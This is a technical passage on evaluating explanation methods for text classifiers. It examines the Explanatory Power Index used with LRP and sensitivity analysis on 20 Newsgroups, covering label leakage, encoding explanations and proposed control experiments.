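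A more serious objection is that they chose *K* using the same posts on which they reported the accuracy. The highest of several noisy averages tends to be slightly too high. Averaging over ten splits reduces this bias but can't remove it, because a *K* that happens to suit these 7,507 posts will do well in most of the splits. The bias is probably small, since neighbouring values of *K* share most of their votes and so have similar accuracies. It is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.1260, but it could matter for a gap of 0.0098.

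One can classify each post in the labelled half by its neighbours among the other labelled posts, choose the *K* that works best there, and use it once on the other half. One can also give closer neighbours more weight, as the Bangla study's classifier does by adding up similarities. Distant neighbours then have less influence, so the result should depend less on *K*.

### Distance and number of coordinates

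Euclidean distance sounds like a substantial choice, but the scaling to length 1 makes it equivalent to another common one. For two vectors *a* and *b* of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2·(a·b)

and a·b is the cosine of the angle between them. The smallest distance always goes with the largest cosine, so ranking neighbours by cosine similarity would give exactly the same index.

Scaling can change a document's nearest neighbours. For example, before scaling, the document vector (7, 4) is 8.1 away from (14, 8) and 4.2 away from (4, 7). After scaling, (7, 4) and (14, 8) coincide because they point in the same direction, and (4, 7) is 0.53 away. Without scaling, two posts on the same topic could be far apart merely because the model gave one of them a much higher class score for LRP to distribute.

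Two other changes, which Arras and colleagues didn't try, could affect the ranking more. Common words probably give the unweighted averages a large shared component unrelated to topic. Subtracting the mean document vector before scaling would remove it, which might help the uniform baseline more than LRP. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would stop a few large coordinates from dominating the distance. Element-wise weighting tends to enlarge coordinates that are already large, so this division could reduce its advantage, or increase it if those coordinates are mostly noise.

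The nearest-neighbour classifier, which the paper describes as an unbiased common basis for comparing models, measures distance in a very different space for each model. In the SVM's space of 70,631 coordinates, two posts that share no words have a cosine of zero and are always √2, or about 1.41, apart, even if both are about hockey. In the 300-coordinate word2vec space, two posts about hockey can be close without sharing a word. The network's higher score could therefore come partly from the pretrained word vectors.

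One could separate the effect of the model from that of the vector space by using the SVM's relevances to weight word2vec vectors, so that both models produce vectors in the same space. If the SVM then scored as well as CNN2, the original difference would have been due to the space. One could also put the network's word-level relevances into a vector with one entry per word. Arras and colleagues report neither comparison. They do count it as a practical advantage of the network that its vectors score slightly better with far fewer dimensions.

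### A single dataset and few later uses

All these results come from one collection of English posts and one kind of task. Topic classification suits word lists, because many topics have their own vocabulary. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional networks outperformed linear classifiers that used TFIDF scores only when there were millions of documents. The network and the SVM might rank differently on a collection of that size, or on a task such as sentiment classification, where combinations of words matter more.

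The scores also depend on the number of posts. With about 3,750 labelled posts and twenty topics, each topic has nearly 190 potential neighbours. If each had only ten, a vote among 14 neighbours, the *K* at which the SVM did best, would have to include posts on other topics. If the twenty topics were merged into the six broad groups that the researchers used for their maps, confusing two computer newsgroups would no longer count as a mistake, so a method that separates broad subjects well but related ones badly would rank higher.

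Nobody seems to have used the index itself to check these possibilities. Replications or later uses under its name are hard to find, although other researchers may have followed similar steps without naming it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a review by three of the five researchers, presents the comparison of the network and the SVM by highlighting words in an example post.

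The broader idea of testing whether another model can predict the right class from an explanation is more common, though still unusual. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 312 papers on explanation methods, calls this target discriminativeness and lists nine papers that test it. Some train a classifier on the explanations, and others cluster the explanations, then compare the result with the true classes. Their explanations are often texts or learned representations, whereas the EPI starts from scores for individual words. The review counts such tests as evidence of how well explanations distinguish classes, and lists other tests for whether an explanation is correct about the model.

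## Why the score belongs to the model and the explanation together

Arras and colleagues write the index as a function of the explained model *f* and the relevance map *R*, their term for the scores that an explanation method assigns:

EPI(f, R) = max_K KNN_accuracy({d(x⁽¹⁾), …, d(x⁽ᴺ⁾)}, K)

Here d(x) is the document summary vector of post *x*, and *N* is the number of test posts. They offer the index as a measure of a model's explanatory power, which can reasonably depend on both *f* and *R*. But they also use it to support the claim that LRP gives better explanations than SA, which is a claim about *R* alone. This use is riskier, because changing the model can change the score even if the explanation method stays the same.

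*Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (2024) proposes similar metrics for neural networks that rank search results, and applies the same explanation algorithm to every network. The paper states that these metrics measure how well a network can be explained with that algorithm, not how good the algorithm itself is.

### A faithful explanation can score lower

Suppose a network has learned to recognise topics by the names of frequent posters. The test posts come from a later period and few of those people appear in them, so the network classifies only 30 per cent of the posts correctly. LRP describes this network accurately by giving most of the relevance to names. The word vectors of names contain little information about hockey or medicine, so posts on the same topic end up far apart, and the index is perhaps 0.35.

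Now suppose another network classifies 80 per cent of the posts correctly, and its explanation method ignores the network's calculations. The method looks up a fixed list of typical words for the predicted topic and gives a score of 1 to every word in the post that is on the list. If the network predicts space, the document vector is built from words such as "orbit" and "launch", even if the network relied on something else. The index might be 0.78.

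The word list's much higher score in this invented example doesn't show that it is a better explanation than LRP's. LRP's faithful explanation scored badly because the network it described had learned little about topics. The word list scored well because the other network's predictions were mostly right. It also benefited from label leakage, since the choice of words passes the predicted label on to the second classifier.

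The index gives the right answer for someone who only wants good features for sorting posts, because the strong network with the word list produces better features. It is wrong only as a measure of how well each method describes its network.

### Where the information comes from

LRP and SA calculate their scores from the text and the trained model. Anyone who had both could repeat the calculation, so the document vector can't contain any information about the true topic that is missing from the text and the model together. Let *Y* be the true topic, *X* the text, *M* the trained model and *D* the document vector. Then

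I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; X, M) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; M | X)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. The first step is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which says that a calculation cannot add information about anything outside its inputs. It also holds for explanation methods that draw random samples, because the random numbers have no connection with the topic.

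On the right-hand side, I(Y; X) is the information the text itself contains about the topic. I(Y; M | X) is the information the model adds for someone who has the text but doesn't fully know how words relate to topics. The model learned those relationships from 11,314 labelled training posts. The explanation method has no term of its own because it is a fixed formula that uses no labelled data.

Even so, the same word2vec vectors gave an index of 0.6208 with equal weights and 0.8076 with element-wise LRP for CNN2. Some of this gain may come from information that the weighted sum keeps and the plain average loses. The rest comes from arranging the information so that a nearest-neighbour vote can use it.

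The small example below shows how the arrangement can matter. Each post has two coordinates. The first is positive for hockey and negative for medicine, and the second is unrelated to the topic.

| Post | Topic | Original vector | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hockey | (1, 9) | (1, 0.09) |
| B | Hockey | (1, −8) | (1, −0.08) |
| C | Medicine | (−1, 8) | (−1, 0.08) |

In the original vectors, A is 2.2 away from C and 17 away from B, so a vote with one neighbour puts A in medicine. Suppose a trained model scores hockey as the first coordinate plus a tenth of the second, and predicts hockey if the result is positive. It classifies all three posts correctly. Its gradient is (1, 0.1), so SA gives the coordinates scores of 1 and 0.01. Multiplying each vector by these scores produces the last column, where A is 0.17 away from B and 2.0 away from C, so the vote is now correct.

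The weighted vectors contain no new information, since multiplying the second coordinate by 100 would restore the originals. The model had learned to ignore that coordinate, and SA's weights reflect this. If the model had learned to rely on the second coordinate instead, SA would have described the model just as accurately but made the vote worse.

One could measure how much of the gain requires an explanation by running the same vote on the network's internal values. CNN2 reduces each post to 800 maxima before it computes the class scores, and these maxima could serve as a document vector. If the resulting index were close to 0.8076, most of the gain would come from the model's training. Arras and colleagues report no such comparison.

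The second classifier also has its own source of labels. It votes with the true topics of about 3,750 test posts, which the explained model never saw. The index can therefore exceed the explained model's own accuracy, as it does for all three networks:

| Model | Test accuracy | EPI with LRP (element-wise for the networks) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 79.79% | 80.45% |
| CNN2 | 80.19% | 80.76% |
| CNN3 | 79.75% | 80.34% |
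| SVM | 80.10% | 79.78% |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of posts, and the differences are small. Still, an index above the model's accuracy doesn't mean the explanation contains knowledge the model lacks, because the extra labels could account for the higher index.

### How much each choice changed the index

The published scores cover three networks, each with two explanation methods and two ways of weighting the word vectors. Arras and colleagues don't average these twelve scores, but doing so gives a rough idea of how much each choice mattered. The averages below are new arithmetic on their figures:

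| Choice | Average EPI | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Network | CNN1 0.7884, CNN2 0.7921, CNN3 0.7874 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Explanation method | LRP 0.7931, SA 0.7855 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Weighting | Element-wise 0.8001, word-level 0.7785 | 2.2 percentage points |

By the same calculation, the weighting accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance among the twelve scores, the explanation method for 11 per cent and the network for 3 per cent. The effect of the explanation method also depends on the weighting. LRP's average lead over SA is 1.0 percentage points with element-wise weighting and 0.5 with word-level weighting, so there is no single figure for how much better LRP is, even on these three networks.

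The three networks are too similar for the small difference between their scores to show that the index is insensitive to the explained model. They share the same basic design, training posts and word vectors, and their accuracies lie within half a percentage point of each other. Testing the effect of a weak model would mean adding one to the table, for instance by stopping the training of CNN2 after a single pass through the posts. Its index should fall, according to the information argument, but the size of the drop can't be worked out from the published scores.

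### Which comparisons are valid

The published scores allow several comparisons, each of which answers a different question:

| What changes | Example | Difference in EPI | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | LRP and SA, both element-wise for CNN2 | 0.0083 | Which method gives more useful features for this model |
| Feature construction | Element-wise and word-level LRP for CNN2 | 0.0229 | Which construction works better with LRP and this model |
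| Explained model | CNN2 and CNN3, both with element-wise LRP | 0.0042 | Which model gives more useful features when LRP explains it |
| Explained model and vector space | CNN2 and the SVM, both with LRP | 0.0098 | Which whole procedure works better |
| Model and explanation, or neither | Element-wise LRP for CNN2, and TFIDF | 0.1260 | What training and explanation add together |

Of these, only the comparison of LRP with SA tests explanation methods, because only the method changes. A researcher could add more methods, as long as they all explain the same network for the same target class and are scored with the same weighting, neighbour vote and random splits. A score for LRP on one network can't be compared with a score for SA on another, because either the method or the network could have caused the difference.

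Comparing networks with LRP held fixed is closer to how Arras and colleagues meant the index to be used, and it is a fair test of explainability as they define it. But a more accurate network will tend to score higher without being any easier to understand, so the index is hard to interpret unless the network's accuracy is reported alongside it.

Even the valid comparison of methods measures usefulness and can't establish faithfulness. Suppose a new method for explaining CNN1 secretly runs CNN2 and returns CNN2's element-wise LRP scores. Its index would be 0.8076, higher than the 0.8045 for LRP applied to CNN1 itself, even though its scores describe a different network. The nearest-neighbour vote uses only the document vectors, so it can't detect the substitution.

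The result may also be specific to the model being explained. LRP beat SA on all four models in the experiment, but all four were about 80 per cent accurate. The ranking might change for a model that performs badly or uses the text differently.

### Agreement with an independent test

Another experiment supports the index's preference for LRP. Poerner and colleagues tested explanation methods on 20 Newsgroups without a second classifier, using hybrid documents, which are texts assembled from sentences of different posts. A method scored a hit if its most relevant word came from a post on the topic that the network had predicted:

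| Explained network | LRP | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads words in sequence | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Word-level SA uses the squared length, which gives the same top word, so it would have had the same hits. The networks also differed from those of Arras and colleagues in having filters five words wide and other pretrained word vectors. LRP's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on one network or on nearest-neighbour voting.

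A deletion experiment by Arras and colleagues suggests a reason for the advantage. They took posts that a network had misclassified and deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true topic. LRP gives its lowest scores to words that counted against the true topic, and deleting these raised accuracy the most. SA gives its lowest scores mostly to words with no influence, and deleting these had even less effect than deleting words at random. Evidence against a class, which SA's scores lack, could also help to separate document vectors.

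The agreement between the two tests is limited evidence. Both rely on the topics of newsgroup posts, so both favour methods that pick out words typical of a topic. They also agree only on the order of two methods. For the convolutional network, the gap was ten percentage points with hybrid documents, but at most 0.8 in the index with word-level weighting. The hybrid documents also did not distinguish LRP from multiplying the gradient by the word vector, since both scored 0.89 on the convolutional network. The two methods are nearly equivalent there, so the test supports preferring this family of methods to gradient size, but provides little evidence about LRP in particular.

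### Separating a method's faults from the model's

The same problem affects other ways of scoring explanations. A common test of robustness changes an input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes. A large change could mean that the explanation method is unstable, but it could also mean that the model treats the two inputs very differently, in which case a good explanation should change.

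Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to remove the model's part by comparing only inputs that the model itself treats as similar. For an image *x* with predicted class *y* and class score F_y(x), they accept another image x̃ if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

Their measure is the average distance between the attributions of *x* and those of such images, so lower is better. They train a separate image-generating network for each *x* to find the images.

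They then compared well-trained models with deliberately undertrained ones, which the newsgroup experiment had not done. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two models had accuracies of 99.1 and 69.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. An older measure called sensitivity ranked the explanation methods differently for good and bad models. For example, it placed Integrated Gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 model but fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models.

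A stable order suggests that the measure depends less on how well the model was trained, but it doesn't show that the order is right. By the definition above, a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would get a perfect result on every model. Kiourti and colleagues also found that robustness and faithfulness can conflict. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of removing pixels.

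Another approach is to measure the effects of the model and the explainer separately. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied SHAP, a method that estimates each table column's contribution by filling in the other columns from sample data. They first trained the model five times with different random seeds, keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Then they explained one trained model five times with different sample data. On small datasets of 392 and 988 rows, changing the model generally altered the explanations more than changing the sample data did. The reverse was true on datasets of about 45,000 rows, though the pattern also depended on the type of model.

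This procedure would be easy to adapt to the EPI. LRP and SA involve no random sampling, so if someone retrained CNN2 and kept the splits fixed, any change in the index would come from the model. But the procedure would measure only how much the index varies, so it would not detect a method that was wrong in the same way every time.

### Equally accurate models can have different attributions

Comparing only models with the same accuracy doesn't remove the model's influence on the score, because equally accurate models can rely on different parts of the input (the Rashomon effect).

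Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 networks to classify news texts and 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks within 5 per cent of the best accuracy and compared attributions only for inputs on which two networks predicted the same class. The networks' output probabilities were almost identical, but their most important features often differed considerably. For gradient-based methods on the simpler tabular datasets, the differences were smaller when measured by the distance between attribution scores instead of the overlap of the top features.

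LRP is affected too. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) applied LRP and three other explanation methods to groups of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to less overlap between the top features than changing the order of the training data or which neurons were randomly switched off during training. They caution that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently.

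Linear models such as the SVM have a related problem even without random starting weights. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 divisions of the data, but in none for weakly regularised models.

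The disagreement may be greater between different types of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used 24 datasets to compare SHAP scores for models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5. Agreement was high between tree-based models and much lower between tree-based and linear ones. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions between features. A feature's SHAP score can depend on the other features in a tree-based model, but not in a linear one, where it is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. CNN2 and the SVM differ in a similar way, since only CNN2 can respond to pairs of words.

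*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. An EPI calculated from a single training run has the same limitation.

Different attributions don't necessarily produce a different index, though. If one network relies on "orbit" and another on "rocket", their document vectors may still be close, because the two words have similar word2vec vectors. In the SVM's space, where every word has its own coordinate, swapping one word for the other would change the vectors much more. The networks' index could therefore be stable even if their explanations are not. To find out, one could train each of the three networks 20 times and check whether the spread of the index within each design is smaller than the 0.0042 difference between CNN2 and CNN3.

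## How the predicted label gets into the features

Arras and colleagues explain the class the model predicts, so the prediction can affect every coordinate of the document summary vector. If the predicted class can be inferred from the vector, a nearest-neighbour vote can do well by recovering that prediction, whether or not the scores pick out the right words.

### The predicted class in a linear model

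The effect is easiest to derive for a linear model that has no biases and applies the same weights to every word. If *c* is the target class, LRP gives coordinate *i* of word *t* the relevance R_{i,t} = w_{c,i}·x_{i,t}. Putting this into the element-wise construction gives

d_i = Σ_t R_{i,t}·x_{i,t} = w_{c,i}·Σ_t x_{i,t}²

A sum of squares is never negative, so each coordinate of the document vector takes the sign of the predicted class's weight, regardless of the words in the document. The sum also treats all words alike, adding the squared coordinates of "the" in the same way as those of "orbit", so in this model LRP adds only the predicted class's weights to the vector.

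In the toy model, explaining class A gave the vector (10, −2). For class B, the sums of squares are still 5 and 2, but the weights change to (−1, 2), so the vector becomes (−5, 4). After scaling to length 1, these two vectors for the same text are 1.94 apart, out of a possible 2.

The other constructions react less strongly to the change of class:

| Document vector | Explaining A | Explaining B | Distance after scaling |
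|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, element-wise | (10, −2) | (−5, 4) | 1.94 |
| SA, element-wise | (12, 2) | (3, 8) | 1.00 |
| LRP, word-level | (7, 4) | (1, 1) | 0.27 |
| SA, word-level | (15, 10) | (15, 10) | 0 |

For each of the three convolutional networks, ranking the four constructions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by index score. One invented document can't establish a cause, and better explanations could produce the same order. Still, leakage could explain the advantage of element-wise weighting at least as well as the idea that it separates the meanings of ambiguous words.

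With real word vectors, the element-wise vectors of a linear model could encode little more than the predicted class. In a long post, the sums of squares should be close to values typical of English text. Posts with the same predicted class would then have almost the same vector after scaling, even if they shared few words.

A convolutional network follows this pattern only approximately. LRP there is roughly the gradient times the input, so

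d_i ≈ Σ_t g_{i,t}·x_{i,t}²

where g_{i,t} is the gradient of the predicted class's score. In the linear model, this gradient is the same for every word. In the network, it depends on which filters respond and where, and it is zero for words outside every filter's best position. The same coordinate can therefore be positive for one post about space and negative for another, and the vector keeps some information about which words mattered. Biases and the stabilising term cause further deviations. The predicted class still has a strong influence, because LRP starts from that class's score and uses its weights to divide the relevance among the filters.

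The SVM is also linear, but its document vector has a separate entry for each word. Apart from its share of the bias, each non-zero entry has the sign of the word's weight for the predicted class. The vector also shows which words the post contains, so it encodes more than the label.

### Comparing the index with the model's accuracy

A label-only control gives the second classifier only the predicted label. For the nearest-neighbour test, one could replace each document vector with a list of twenty numbers, with a one for the predicted topic and zeros elsewhere. All posts with the same prediction would then have the same vector, and the vote would choose the most common true topic among them. That topic is the predicted one as long as the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, so the control should be about as accurate as the model.

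Arras and colleagues did not run this control, but each model's test accuracy is an estimate of what the result would have been. The best EPI is above that estimate by 0.66 percentage points for CNN1, 0.57 for CNN2 and 0.59 for CNN3, and below it by 0.32 for the SVM. Element-wise LRP scores higher than the model's own accuracy on all three networks, while the other eleven attribution scores are below the accuracy of the models they explain. For example, word-level LRP reaches 78.47 per cent for CNN2, about 1.7 points less than the label alone should provide.

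The index also leaves out 25 very short test posts. If CNN2 misclassified all of them, its accuracy on the remaining posts would be 80.46 per cent, and its lead would shrink from 0.57 to 0.30 points, or about 11 posts in each half. The standard deviation of its index over the ten splits is 0.41 points.

These results therefore do not show that the document vectors carry more information than the prediction. This is an inference from the published scores, and it doesn't rule out that the vectors do carry more. A vote could correct some of the model's mistakes and spoil an equal number of its correct predictions, leaving accuracy unchanged. Counting how often the vote is right on posts the model misclassified would test this, because a vote based only on the predicted label would be wrong on nearly all of them.

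The attribution vectors did best with 6 to 17 neighbours and the baselines with one, which is also compatible with leakage. Suppose that 80 per cent of the posts with a given predicted topic really belong to it, and the rest are spread evenly over four other topics. A label-only vote with one neighbour would copy the true topic of a random post with the same prediction, and would be right about 65 per cent of the time. With ten neighbours, the predicted topic would have an outright majority in about 97 per cent of votes, so accuracy would be close to 80 per cent.

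The uniform and TFIDF baselines don't use the prediction. Element-wise LRP for CNN2 scored 0.1260 higher than TFIDF on the same word vectors, but a predicted label without any explanation would also have scored about 0.12 higher. A fairer baseline would attach the predicted label to the unweighted mean of the word vectors. To beat it, attribution scores would have to add information beyond the label and the average content of the text.

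### Selections that work as a code

A more extreme form of the problem can occur in methods that train a network to produce explanations. A selector network chooses a few parts of each input, and a predictor network, trained together with the selector, predicts the label from those parts. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the selector can classify the input itself and pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of parts. For handwritten digits, it could select one background pixel for every image of a 3 and another for every image of a 7. The predictor could then distinguish the digits by which pixel was selected, ignoring the pixel's colour.

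They proved that this is the best strategy when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the training penalises each extra selection. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to any number of classes and finds that such methods can still leak information.

To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. During training, they hid each feature with probability one half, independently of the input. The evaluator therefore learned to predict labels from the values of the remaining features and could not learn what a particular selection meant. They also used random selections to train the predictor in their own explanation method, REAL-X.

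For digits, they chose settings for each method that selected as few pixels as possible while keeping accuracy within 5 per cent of a model that used the whole image. That model was 97.8 per cent accurate. The methods scored as follows on 10,000 test images:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel selected | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
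| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X and INVASE are earlier methods that train the selector and predictor together. L2X's own predictor reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from one pixel, but the evaluator was barely more accurate than random guessing among ten digits. A researcher who judged L2X by its own predictor would have ranked it first.

In another test, two radiologists ranked the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57. L2X's own predictor had been right on 75.0 per cent of the test X-rays, but EVAL-X, the separate evaluator, was right on only 54.0 per cent when given L2X's selections. EVAL-X's low accuracy was consistent with the radiologists' low ranking of L2X, though the evidence is limited because the test involved only two radiologists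 and one diagnosis.

LRP isn't trained to help the second classifier succeed, but its formula can still produce a code, as in the linear model. The nearest-neighbour classifier can use such a code because the vectors of its labelled neighbours were made with the same explanation method. In this respect it is more like the predictors of L2X and INVASE than an evaluator trained on random selections.

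### Explanations that depend on a class

Most attribution methods give different scores depending on which class they explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent and lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM (a method for image networks) as examples. LRP also fits the definition. The paper shows that class-dependent methods can leak information, with different consequences for the true label and the predicted label.

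If a method explains the true label, its explanation can predict that label better than the complete input does. Suppose a patient's discharge summary implies a 55 per cent chance of readmission and includes the words "denies chest pain". If the patient was readmitted, the explanation may leave out "denies", and the remaining words may suggest an 80 per cent chance. If the patient was not readmitted, the explanation would leave out evidence for readmission instead. In both cases, the outcome appears more predictable than it was, because the method used the true label to decide what to leave out.

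This can't happen on average if the method explains the predicted label, because that label is calculated from the input. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than the complete input justifies.

The nearest-neighbour test falls under the second case. If CNN2 mistakes a post about hockey for one about baseball, LRP explains the score for baseball, and the document vector probably moves towards those of other posts with that prediction. Leakage then leads the vote to repeat the network's mistake, just as it helps the vote when the network is right. The test would be invalid if LRP had explained the score for the true topic instead. With a linear model and element-wise weighting, the signs of the coordinates would then be nearly enough to identify the true topic.

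Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. For each dataset, they trained one surrogate evaluator on inputs with random parts hidden. They then gave it the highest-scoring 1 per cent of each input, then 2 per cent, and so on, and recorded the average log-likelihood of the true labels, which is higher when the evaluator assigns those labels higher probability. On all three datasets, when the methods explained the true label, many of them selected parts of the input that gave a higher average log-likelihood than the full input did.

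An imperfect evaluator could also produce this result, for instance if it handled short inputs better than long ones. The researchers estimated this error with two methods that don't depend on a class, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. These favour features that keep the predicted probabilities of all classes close to their values for the complete input. In theory they can't beat the complete input on average, so any lead must come from errors in the evaluator. Each led slightly on one dataset, but by less than the class-dependent methods did, which suggests that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' lead.

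The results were less clear when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted label. The table gives the best average log-likelihood over all fractions of the input, where values closer to zero are better. The first column also includes REAL-X, which doesn't depend on a class either:

| Data | Best method that considers all classes | Best method that explains the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
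| Electrocardiograms | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated Gradients, −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap in every case except the retinal photographs. Explaining the predicted class is therefore not necessarily a disadvantage in practice, even with an evaluator that can't learn a code. Jethani and colleagues suggest this is because the methods in the first column don't directly optimise the measure.

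### A definition of encoding

A random-selection evaluator can still rank some encoding explanations too high. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition that makes this clear. They consider explanations that select part of an input, and separate the values of the selected features from the fact that the method selected those features. Let x_v = a mean that the features in the set *v* have the values *a*, and let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly *v* and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label *y* and E_v are dependent given x_v = a. For such a selection,

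P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The choice of features can contain information about the label that the features' values lack. For example, a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia or a cold could select the patient's height when pneumonia is more likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither value indicates pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the more likely diagnosis.

Encoding can also occur when the selected features are relevant. Puli and colleagues use three independent inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. With probability 0.9, the label equals *a* if *c* is 1, or *b* if *c* is 0. An explanation selects *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, and never shows *c*.

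Suppose the explanation shows that *a* is 1. Since it selected *a*, we know that *c* is 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. If we knew that *a* is 1 but not that it had been selected, the probability would be 0.7, the average of 0.9 when *c* is 1 and 0.5 when *c* is 0. The explanation is encoding because the choice of feature depends on *c*, which the explanation doesn't show.

EVAL-X, at its theoretical optimum, uses the probability of 0.7 and gives this explanation an average log-likelihood of about −0.44. An explanation that always selects *c* is not encoding, but it scores only about −0.69 because *c* alone carries no information about the label. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding explanation higher. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X is never encoding, but this guarantee is of little use if explanations must be short and none can reach the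 best possible score. Tests that remove the selected features and retrain a model lack even this guarantee.

They propose another score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the selected values, and is zero only for explanations that don't encode. For any pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, a large enough α ranks them correctly. The researchers used α = 20 throughout. This separated the known cases in their experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee that one value works for every pair.

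One experiment used images made of four patches. The colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal on the right set the label, dog or cat. With EVAL-X, an explanation that selected only the deciding animal scored −0.41, better than one that always selected the lower animal, which scored −0.61. With STRIPE-X, the first scored −0.87 and the second −0.61, reversing the order. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the deciding animal in every image and never the colour. Training with random selections did not prevent this kind of encoding.

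They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and list all the words it had based its judgement on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film after any swap, but not the closing words that determined which adjective this was. The explanations scored −2.78 with STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 limit for explanations that don't encode.

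The definition doesn't apply directly to document summary vectors, which weight words instead of selecting them. But we can still ask whether the weights improve the vote because they emphasise informative words or because they carry the predicted label.

### Controls for the nearest-neighbour test

Several controls could help to answer this question. Each repeats the test with one thing changed:

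| Control | Change | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Replace the document vector with the predicted label | The accuracy that the prediction provides by itself |
| Fixed target class | Explain the same class for every post | The value of the scores when the choice of class carries no information |
| Random target class | Explain a randomly chosen class for each post | How strongly the choice of class shapes the vector |
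| Shuffled scores | Exchange the scores among the words of each post | Whether it matters which word gets which score |
| Random weights | Explain an untrained model | What the model's design and the word vectors provide without training |
| New labels | Use second-task labels that the model never learned | Whether the vectors help when the prediction is not the answer |

With a fixed target class, the vectors may legitimately do badly, because scores for the class "space" can separate space from other topics but may not distinguish hockey from baseball. One could repeat the test for all twenty classes and average the results. Joining the twenty vectors together would be less suitable, because the combined features could reveal the predicted label again. For the SVM, the entries of each vector add up to the class score, so the largest of the twenty sums would identify the predicted class.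 Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath think explanations of one fixed class are useful in their own right, for example to find which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacterial growth, but they consider how best to evaluate them an open question.

If the target class were chosen at random, vectors that contained only the class would score about 5 per cent, the rate for guessing among twenty topics. A smaller fall in accuracy would mean that the text still determines much of the vector. However, a fall alone doesn't prove leakage, because explanations of the wrong class may also emphasise less useful words.

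Shuffling works best with word-level weights, since each word then has one number to exchange. Element-wise LRP scores contain the word's coordinates as a factor. Moving these scores to another word can change the signs of the document vector, so it may destroy the code for the label as well as the match between scores and words. To avoid this, one could divide each score by its coordinate where the coordinate is not zero, shuffle the results, and multiply them by the coordinates of the new words. In the linear model, the document vector would then not change, because every word has the same weights.

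Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues cite a finding that models with random parameters can produce explanations that look acceptable. But an untrained model also makes poor predictions, so using one as a control removes both the learned scores and the useful label. A stricter control would take the predicted class from the trained model and compute the scores for that class with the untrained one. If the index stayed near 80 per cent, the label would be enough to explain it. That result is likely for a linear model with element-wise LRP, since twenty random sets of weights would encode the label about as well as twenty learned ones.

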